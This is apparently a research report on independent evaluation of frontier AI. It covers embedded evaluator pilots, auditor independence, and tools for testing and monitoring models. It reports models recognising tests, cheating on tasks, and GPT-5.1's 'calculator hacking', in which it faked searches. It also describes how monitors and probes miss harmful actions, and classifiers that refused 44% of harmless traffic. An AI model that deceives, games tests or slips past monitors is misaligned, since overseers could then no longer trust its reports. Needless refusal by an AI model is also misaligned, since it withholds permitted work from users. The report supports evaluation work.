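| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
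|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Systems seen | Internal tools and systems, nearly as Anthropic's risk team sees them | Selected models, checkpoints and training data, monitoring systems and what they flagged | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, selected alignment tests and many past transcripts |
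| Own tools | Unclear | OpenAI provides tools and computing for independent tests; use of Apollo's own is unclear | Some, on the models available |
| Pay | Unclear | Unclear, although OpenAI offers payment to assessors in general | None, but OpenAI covers computing |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
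| Publication | METR publishes its assessments | Two public reports | A public report on released models only |

All three evaluators can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Without this disclosure, readers might mistake a redacted report for a complete one.

Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction matters for investigating incidents. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

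Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the work. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so somebody outside the team that built the internal-only models will see the results on them, though the public will not.

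METR also plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. METR can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, and OpenAI's monitoring records. It will choose its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI and METR have only provisionally agreed on the second assessment, which will test OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire, the fourth assessor, is assigned to work on interpretability.

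Anthropic is also working with a much larger partner, the consultancy Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for paying them. Accenture makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has an interest in customers trusting the models it evaluates.

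### The dispute over Apollo's access

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo believed OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at another group, Nightingale, thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result.

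Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI called Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation. OpenAI generally holds that access should depend on what each evaluation needs. Its announcement promised assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. OpenAI said in 2025 that it normally shares models intended for release and gives deeper access only where an important safety question requires it, under strict security.

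A narrow scope can be reasonable if the question is narrow too. In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in a single training run. Apollo's assignment is broader. OpenAI's announcement listed four claims for Apollo to check, including that models had not attempted subversion while OpenAI staff were using them. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo can't check that claim, because records from one part of one model's training don't show what other models did while staff were using them.

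The complaint that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise is easier to settle, because Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz also concludes that the programme doesn't meet the pledge, though he welcomes it and calls the four assessors good choices. He hopes OpenAI will use the pilots to move towards fuller access. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to what both chief executives promised.

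### Running tools on real records

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes. Even an evaluator that spends months inside a developer and writes an excellent report will improve its tools only if it can run them there.

Goodfire is the clearest case of an outside tool being used inside a developer, because it is due to use its own platform at OpenAI. Transluce is the next clearest, but its terms don't specify whether it may run Docent, its agent-analysis program, on existing transcripts from OpenAI's training and evaluation runs or only on new ones it generates itself. Which of these it may use greatly affects what Transluce can learn.

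Suppose Transluce could run a monitor on 100,000 old transcripts and it raised 2,000 alarms. One person could check a random sample of 300 in about 50 hours, at ten minutes each, which fits easily within six weeks. If half the sampled alarms were correct, the share of correct alarms among all 2,000 would be between about 44% and 56%. The result would apply only to training and evaluation runs, not to customers' requests.

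METR's staff at Anthropic have wide access to the company's internal tools, so they will often find it easiest to investigate with those. They will learn a lot about how Anthropic's systems fail, but METR's own software may get little use. The same could happen to Apollo's software at OpenAI, which provides the tools for Apollo's tests.

Makers also have reason to be careful about bringing their best tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do. A developer that sees an evaluator's test questions could train its next model on them, even by accident, and the test would stop measuring what it was meant to. Transluce will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, so it must either protect its tests by technical means or trust OpenAI. A maker that hides its test can't ask the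 developer's engineers to explain the results in full, which would be one of the main benefits of working on site.

### Finding out which findings were right

Outside evaluators seldom learn whether they were right. A team that tests a model for a week may report that the model probably can't carry out a certain attack. If OpenAI's security staff later find the model attempting that attack, they have no general duty to tell the team. If they don't, the team may reuse the flawed test on the next model.

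OpenAI made a useful exception when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. It wanted to know how dangerous the models could become if somebody deliberately trained them to be harmful. Few outsiders had the computing infrastructure to run such an experiment, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with outside reviewers over several weeks and asked for their recommendations. It changed the experiment in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. But the reviewers were working on OpenAI's method, and any improvement went into OpenAI's next experiment.

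The embedded pilots could provide more of this feedback. Apollo will be able to ask researchers about the context of a suspicious record. An agent that deletes a log file might be hiding something or following a clean-up routine, and an engineer who knows the system could often tell Apollo which. METR will have the records of OpenAI's monitors alongside the model's attempts at tasks. If either METR's search or the monitors caught a harmful action that the other missed, both organizations will learn about a specific error.

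Such comparisons can still miss the most important failures. If METR's and OpenAI's monitors miss the same sabotage, neither organization has a reason to look again. This is more likely when they use similar methods, such as having a language model read the records. Outside evaluators therefore add the most when their tools work differently from the developer's.

### Taking the lessons elsewhere

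Outside evaluators may not be free to use what they learn. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 let them use their own work for research and education, but not commercially. They can't reveal confidential information, and OpenAI must approve each publication. Another clause forbids using confidential information, including the evaluator's own work product, for anything except the evaluator's services to OpenAI. A third excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, but not those covering trade secrets.

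These terms would affect a company like Apollo more than a university. Suppose Apollo, working under them, discovered that agents could hide a file transfer from Watcher, the monitor it sells. Apollo might get permission to publish a paper about it, but adding the example to Watcher could breach the contract. After two years the example would probably be out of date. The excerpts come from agreements for pre-release model tests, and the embedded pilots may have better terms.

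Know-how is harder to control by contract. Apollo's staff will remember which kinds of records deserve a second look, and they can use that knowledge at another developer without copying any files. METR is especially well placed because it works at Anthropic and is due to work at OpenAI, and a failure it sees at both is probably not specific to one company's software. The developers could help by agreeing on a short list of information evaluators may always take with them, such as a general description of a missed failure with the code and product names removed.

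### The price of getting close

An evaluator with better access has more to lose by angering the developer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

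Gyges also objects to METR's personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

METR's published work answers part of this criticism. METR has contradicted Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold and the strength of its monitoring, in reports that Anthropic had the right to redact. Apollo also criticised OpenAI publicly less than three weeks after announcing their pilot. So dependence on access hasn't kept either group quiet, though nobody can see the criticisms that an evaluator decided not to make. Gyges's point about authority also stands, because METR can't make Anthropic act on an alarming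 finding, even if it publishes it.

Money is the most familiar source of pressure. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline, including Transluce for its pilot, but Transluce still depends on OpenAI in other ways. OpenAI has to approve each member of the Transluce team. It can reasonably check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, but it could also use this power to keep out a known critic. The two organisations also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 and haven't settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the second.

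### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured what can happen when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this system for some factories, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

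The trial lasted two years and covered 473 factories. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the standard. The factories then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

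The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from central payment alone. It does show that an auditor can be legally separate from a company and still tell it what it wants to hear. Auditors had a reason to please a factory even if their fee didn't depend on the result, because the factory could hire a more agreeable auditor next time. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on results doesn't remove that kind of pressure.

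The Gujarat system would be harder to use in frontier AI. A regulator needs many qualified auditors to assign them at random, and only a few organisations can do this work at present. Repeating the measurements would be even harder. An engineer can take a second sample from a factory chimney, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model would sabotage its developer. A central body could check evaluators by hiding known failures among the records it gives them and counting how many they find.

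Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. They also recommend waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, and call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess. Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote the paper, so the evaluators themselves recognise the problem.

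### A minimum standard

Evaluators have also tried to strengthen their position by agreeing in advance on what they need. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics they are evaluating. Charnock and colleagues expect standards like this to save time, because developers and evaluators won't have to negotiate every term from the beginning. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

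Common conditions strengthen a small nonprofit's case when a developer offers less than they require, and they let readers compare assessments. But Charnock and colleagues point out that AEF-1 doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary. OpenAI and Apollo could both accept the word "sufficient" and still disagree about whether access to one part of one model's training is enough. A voluntary standard also can't make a developer invite an evaluator back after an unwelcome report.

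Good conditions for an evaluation may not be good conditions for developing a tool. An evaluator needs enough access to reach a conclusion and the freedom to publish it, while a toolmaker needs a steady supply of mistakes and permission to reuse them. The code analyser Astrée improved because its makers worked for years with one demanding customer, whereas Gujarat's auditors became more honest when factories could no longer choose them. A team that refined its monitor inside OpenAI for years would learn far more than a team that a regulator moved between companies, but it would be poorly placed to judge whether that monitor, or OpenAI, is safe. One organisation could help a developer improve a tool while another, with separate funding, tests the result. However, there are few qualified groups and few developers to work with, so the same groups will probably fill both roles for some time.

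## Evaluation tools

Evaluations should be the easiest independent tools to mature without a frontier developer's help. They don't involve reading customers' conversations or interrupting anyone's work, and anyone who can send inputs to a model can run most of them. Developers' access terms limit what evaluators can see of unreleased models, but evaluators can run the same software on public models as often as they can afford.

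### The parts of an evaluation tool

A government institute that wants to know whether a model can break into computers first needs tasks to test it on. A common type is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a secret piece of text on a target computer.

The model also needs an environment to act in. This includes the target computer, the commands the model may use, and a scaffold, which is the software that carries out those commands and returns the results. Testers normally put all of this in a sandbox, a sealed-off system where the model can't damage anything outside it.

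A scorer then decides whether the model succeeded. This is easy when the model only had to find the text, but much harder for an open question, such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI wrote in its first year, describes how the institute graded answers to such questions. Experts wrote a marking guide, a language model used it to grade the answers, and the institute calibrated those grades against scores from human experts.

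Finally, someone has to analyse the records, because a low score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that a faulty command stopped it at the first step.

An evaluation tool's software can be mature even if the test it runs is not valid. Mature software runs a test the same way every time, works with many models and keeps complete records. A test is valid if its score shows what the user wants to know, such as how a model will behave after release. Users soon notice most software faults because a run crashes or a feature is missing, but an invalid test can run for years without any such sign.

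UK AISI listed several ways a test can give misleading results. Testing directly whether a model can help cause mass harm would be dangerous, so evaluators use safer tasks as proxies and then have to show that the proxies are good. A model may score too low because the testers didn't find the right instructions or software for it, or too high because they tuned these on the same tasks they later used to score it. The institute concluded that nobody should make strong claims based on automated tests alone. More users would help fix these problems only if some of them could compare the scores with evidence from outside the test.

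### Inspect

According to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025), JJ Allaire, founder of the statistics software company RStudio, developed Inspect during a sabbatical with UK AISI. The institute released it in May 2024 and wrote its own tests in it. Inspect therefore had a demanding user in the same organisation from the beginning, as the intrusion detector Bro did. Inspect keeps tasks, agents, tools and scorers separate, so a team can try a new agent scaffold on old tasks without rewriting the rest.

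Later in 2024 the institute and two partners, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, released a library of ready-made tests. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been building their own private versions of the same published tests, which wasted work and left nobody to review them. Tests of agents had been especially slow to set up, but the library let users start one with a single command.

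Apollo Research had more to lose than most from switching to Inspect, because it already had a framework designed for its own needs and had used it for tens of thousands of test runs. It expected the move to take weeks and introduce new bugs. It would also lose control over design. Apollo's framework emphasised type safety, a way of catching certain programming errors early, and Inspect did not. But converting its tests for partners who used different software had been painful, and Apollo hoped that evaluators would settle on one standard.

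By its own account, Apollo expected Inspect to add features including secure sandboxes for agents and tools for tests that use a model's internal activity. It was therefore relying partly on Inspect's maintainers, who it thought would keep the software going for at least a few years. UK AISI later quoted Apollo as citing these "features which would take us months to build ourselves", which sounds as if Inspect already had them.

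Use has grown a lot since then. METR built its own open-source evaluation platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to Inspect. By June 2026, the library had more than 200 tests, and Inspect itself had nearly five times as many contributors as in 2024. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that Allaire founded, now develops Inspect with the institute, according to UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation.

Growth also changed how people contribute. In 2024 Allaire invited anyone to add tests to the library. The London nonprofit that now maintains it accepts code only from people it has already approved, according to Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals*. Other users who find a fault can upload the logs of the run, which the maintainers use to work out its cause and severity. This gives the maintainers feedback from real deployment, including the failed cases, without requiring a frontier developer.

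On June 18, 2026, UK AISI published an engineering playbook about the rest of the equipment that large-scale testing needs. It has five layers:

- **Evaluate** covers the test framework itself, which is where Inspect belongs.
- **Isolate** covers sandboxes, with stricter containment for riskier tests.
- **Connect** is a system between researchers and the companies whose models they call, which lets an organisation audit the calls and control their cost.
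- **Run** covers researchers' machines, data and computing.
- **Scale** covers the use of supercomputers to run the largest open-weight models.

UK AISI says that every team attempting serious evaluation had been building much of this from scratch. The playbook passes on two years of experience in running tests, but none of the five layers covers how well a score predicts a model's behaviour after release.

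### Which frontier developers use Inspect

Lists of companies that use Inspect are common, but they go well beyond what the companies' own documents support. Husain, for example, writes that many of the largest AI companies have adopted Inspect as their preferred framework, "including Anthropic, DeepMind, and Grok".

The most specific evidence comes from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It reports that the company used Inspect to run CyBench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and that Grok 4 solved 43% of them without guidance. The card doesn't mention Inspect for any of the many other tests it reports.

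Anthropic built Petri, its automated testing tool, on Inspect, and users run Petri through it. The evidence for other developers is indirect. Allaire wrote in 2024 that frontier labs had contributed code, but didn't name them. UK AISI's 2026 announcement names Apollo and METR as users, but no frontier developer. The library includes hacking challenges from Google DeepMind, which shows only that the challenges run in Inspect. Google DeepMind and OpenAI may use Inspect privately. At least two frontier developers have therefore worked with Inspect, but Husain's claim that it is their preferred framework goes much further.

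### Docent

The record of an agent's work on a single task can be as long as a book, so nobody can read thousands of them. Transluce built Docent to analyze these records. A user selects a set of them, and a language model reads each one and answers a question about it, such as what mistakes the agent made. In an example from Transluce's documentation, Docent does this for 100 records and then sorts the answers into groups. Transluce recommends splitting the groups further until each describes a failure specific enough for the model's developer to fix.

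Docent can help evaluators make a test more valid without production data. If Docent shows that half the failures on a task came from a missing file, the score was measuring the wrong thing, and the evaluator can repair the task. Users can also check Docent's answers by reading some of the records themselves. But Docent only examines the records it is given, so it can't reveal that a working test leaves out something customers do every day.

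Transluce still develops Docent, but it is harder to establish who else uses Docent than who uses Inspect. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI may include a trial of Docent on a frontier developer's training and evaluation records.

### Petri

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 as a free tool for automatically testing how models behave. A user needs to write only a short description of a situation, such as a programming task with a test that no program can pass and an instruction not to alter the test. One model, the auditor, then plays the target model's user and invents the files and command results. The target responds without being told that these are invented, and the auditor can go back and try a different approach. A third model, the judge, scores the record for deception and other bad behaviour.

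The January 2026 version, described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), came with 181 such situations. Anthropic ran each with two auditors and had three judges score every record, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per model.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, and The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri was also used in a joint project with OpenAI. Anthropic then gave Petri to Meridian Labs, which took over its development in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted people across the industry to regard the tool's results as neutral.

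| | Inspect | Docent | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developed at | UK AISI | Transluce | Anthropic |
| Maintained by | UK AISI and Meridian Labs | Transluce | Meridian Labs |
| Users on record | UK AISI, Apollo, METR, xAI, Anthropic | Transluce | Anthropic, UK AISI |

Anthropic has made Petri independent, but Petri isn't evidence that a tool can mature without a frontier developer. One of its main improvements, a filter that rejects implausible moves by the auditor, has a design similar to the one in Anthropic's internal auditing tools. The code analyser Infer, which was independent until Facebook took it over, also gained from a large company's experience.

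It is less clear what Petri's overall scores measure. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ranked models by how often they misbehaved in replies to ordinary public conversations. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which of two explanations is right. Models that behave well in everyday chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's totals may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up, and reveal little about the rare and serious behaviour it was designed to find.

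### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn compared early and late versions of an OpenAI model from one long training run. Signs that the model recognised a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Anthropic distinguishes two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Some clues come from the environment, such as a user who behaves oddly or a password left in an obvious place. Others come from the task itself. A model that discovers its company's crimes and has the power to report them may suspect a test however convincing the details are, and the crimes can't be removed because the test depends on them.

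For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added the filter and rewrote many of the situations. Together, the two changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested. But the more natural situations hid the opportunities for bad behaviour so well that some models never noticed them.

Real materials helped more with the environment. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave a language model pairs of records, one from Petri and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the test. If the model couldn't tell them apart, Petri's record would pass as real half the time. With invented materials, Petri's record passed 4.6% of the time. When the auditor could copy real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), real tool descriptions and real code, this rose to 32.8%.

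Much of that material was not secret. One of the programming problems came from a bug in Matplotlib, a free charting library, and one set of real records came from Kissane's own use of Claude Code. An outside evaluator who uses coding agents every day could collect similar material. Meridian Labs and UK AISI have since built Dish, an add-on that tests a model inside the scaffold it runs in during real use, with that scaffold's own instructions and tools. Meridian Labs says this leaves the auditor with less to invent.

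Some attempts to make Petri's audits more realistic failed. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a follow-up, found that each message looked human but the whole conversation still didn't. Real materials also did little for a scenario in which the target learns that it is about to be shut down. Petri's records passed as real 15.0% of the time with a rewritten description, and adding real materials raised that only to 19.3%. The judge tended to mistake even genuine conversations on harmful subjects for tests.

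It isn't certain how much a model's ability to recognise tests matters in practice. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the more realistic tests as in the others. Either recognition has little effect on cheating, or the improved tests were still too easy to recognise for a difference to appear. The second explanation remains possible, given the success rate of 32.8%.

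### OpenAI's tests from production conversations

OpenAI can make a test realistic more directly, because it can start from real conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) and the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), explain the method.

OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model counts the known kinds. OpenAI uses the counts as a forecast, which it checks after release by repeating the same measurements on real traffic.

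The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI also compared them with its usual tests, which reuse prompts that have caused trouble before. Of 13 cases where a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 and the usual tests in seven. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Many rates hardly changed, and the simulation had a fixed bias that mainly affected its forecasts for those. Of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer than the no-change assumption for eight.

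The audit's best result was finding a behaviour that OpenAI had not been looking for. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking", and it was the only significant new misbehaviour the company knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. The audit found it when OpenAI simulated the launch of a model it had already released. The audit would have found it before the release too, but this is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

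Calculator hacking also had the least accurate forecast. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulation's software and the live system. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

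To measure how well GPT-5.2 recognizes tests, OpenAI showed separate copies of the model records of its work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. OpenAI also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment or about how people were overseeing it.

| Source of the records | Labelled as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
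|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated from real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The copies in the first column recognized tests almost perfectly, but this is less alarming because they had been asked to decide whether they were being tested. They relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The other two columns are better evidence of what the model considered while it worked. On tests for scheming, where recognizing a test matters most, it mentioned being tested for alignment about 1,500 times as often as in real conversations.

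Agents are harder to simulate because an unreleased model can't safely repeat an old task on live systems. OpenAI had another model imitate the systems' responses. OpenAI used about 120,000 records of its own employees' coding agents, along with the original code, a database of past responses and read-only access to the company's network services. A model classifying records as real or simulated was wrong 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. No outside evaluator has a comparable collection of a developer's internal work.

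The method can't replace tests for rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. To test for such failures, evaluators still have to invent situations, which models most easily recognise as tests.

### What evaluators can do without developers' records

Inspect's software matured mainly through evaluators and governments. Unnamed frontier labs contributed some code, but the best-documented improvements came from UK AISI's own needs and from users such as Apollo. None of this depended on production traffic. A sandbox that fails at METR would probably fail at OpenAI too, and either organization could report the failure.

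Evaluators can also make test environments more realistic on their own by using real code and a real scaffold. They can't collect a representative sample of what people currently ask a company's models to do, although public conversations can partly substitute for one. Without such a sample, an evaluator can show that a model sometimes lies about its work, but not how often customers will encounter such lies.

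Developers' records matter most after release. OpenAI could count the real cases of calculator hacking, so it knows that its forecast was 21 times too low. An outside evaluator who made the same mistake would probably never find out, and would use the same method on the next model. A developer could help fix this without handing over any conversations. The evaluator could submit a forecast and a scoring procedure before the release, and the developer could run the procedure on its traffic a month later and send back the rate.

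## Monitoring tools

Monitors depend on live traffic more than evaluations do, because they are meant to find rare harm in ordinary work. Frontier developers have more of that work to monitor than almost anyone else. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on their own monitors, and Apollo has done the same for Watcher.

### From record to decision

Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a folder. A monitor first gathers a record of the context, such as the user's request and the agent's earlier commands. A language model or a probe turns this record into a score. On Apollo Research's scale for Watcher, an ordinary edit scores 1, a reversible disruption to colleagues' work scores 6, and a catastrophe for the whole organisation scores 10. If the score is below a set threshold, the deletion goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor blocks it, asks the user or alerts a reviewer.

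A lower threshold catches more harm but interrupts more harmless work. Apollo lets customers choose their threshold, since a bank will put up with more interruptions than someone building a personal website. It recommends never blocking scores of 1 to 3 and always blocking 9 and 10.

Makers disagree about what the record given to a monitor should contain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own messages or the command results. Adding those made it worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Apollo found that Watcher got worse without the agent's messages, but that leaving out command results saved a lot of money and reduced accuracy only slightly. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that monitors work better when they read a model's reasoning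 as well as its actions. Anthropic and Apollo used different instructions and test cases, so each may be right about its own monitor, and a maker can't safely copy another tool's settings without testing them.

Monitors also differ in when they act. A monitor that blocks actions has to respond within seconds. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the alternative, in which a monitor reads transcripts of what agents have already done and people examine whatever it flags. This leaves time for a slower and more capable model, but the harm may already have happened. Apollo Research's *Watcher* describes a tool of the same name that does both. It blocks single actions and also scores longer stretches of a session in the background, to catch patterns such as an agent repeatedly claiming to have finished without checking its work.

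### Cheap filters and costly judges

A coding agent can take hundreds of actions in a session, so running a strong model on each one would be slow and expensive. Most makers use a cascade, in which a cheap filter checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a more capable judge. The average cost per case is:

cost = filter cost + (share passed on × judge cost)

Anthropic used this design in the classifiers that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a first cascade whose filter used about a third as much compute as its judge and passed on about 10% of traffic. If judging one case takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per case, and the filter uses 77% of that. Anthropic then replaced the filter with a probe, which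 adds almost no compute because it reuses calculations that the model has to make anyway. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the total fell to about 0.055 units per case, roughly an eighth of what the first cascade used.

A cascade also reduces false alarms, because the judge can overrule the filter. But the judge never receives harmful cases that the filter misses, and it can wrongly clear ones that the filter catches. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the judge cut this to 0.4%. On a small set of real harmful actions, adding the judge raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Makers therefore set the filter to be oversensitive, which is acceptable because its false alarms lead only to a second check.

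### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect when people ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Attackers and defenders ask similar questions, so these requests are hard to detect. The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short. But Gemini accepts about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, enough for several complete programs, and older probe designs failed on inputs that long.

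These probes failed because of how they combined their scores. The simplest design scores every token and takes the average. Suppose harmful tokens score +9, ordinary tokens score −1, and the probe flags any input with an average above 0. A request with 50 harmful tokens out of 200 averages +1.5, so the probe flags it. If the same 50 tokens appear in a million-token input, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses them. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the ordinary tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones.

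Taking the highest single score solves this problem, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. They found another good design with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs.

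| Design | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest single score (worst version) | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.06% | 0.7% |

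Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and the new designs performed almost as well without it. The new designs did less well on attacks that developed over several messages. The selected probe missed 26% of these and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%, although the probe's training data included only 41 such attacks. The new designs also gave little extra protection against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

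Kramár and colleagues then paired the selected probe with Flash, a general-purpose language model instructed to judge requests. The probe decided the clear cases and Flash decided the rest. Their error score counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The pair scored better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the scores' margins of error overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. Flash's share of the cases is given as 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix, and the lower figure fits the cost better.

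These results helped Google put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. But the long-input failure is weak evidence for the value of live traffic, because the researchers found it with inputs they constructed by surrounding short requests with public code. These inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. An outside group could have found the same flaw with an open-weight model that accepts long inputs. Google DeepMind's advantages were access to Gemini's internal activity and to ordinary requests from different Google products, which let it train probes on one product's traffic and test them on another's.

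### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's first weapons classifiers blocked far too much, refusing about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The team then greatly expanded its list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more. Wrongful refusals fell to about 1.74%, although the forbidden subjects stayed the same.

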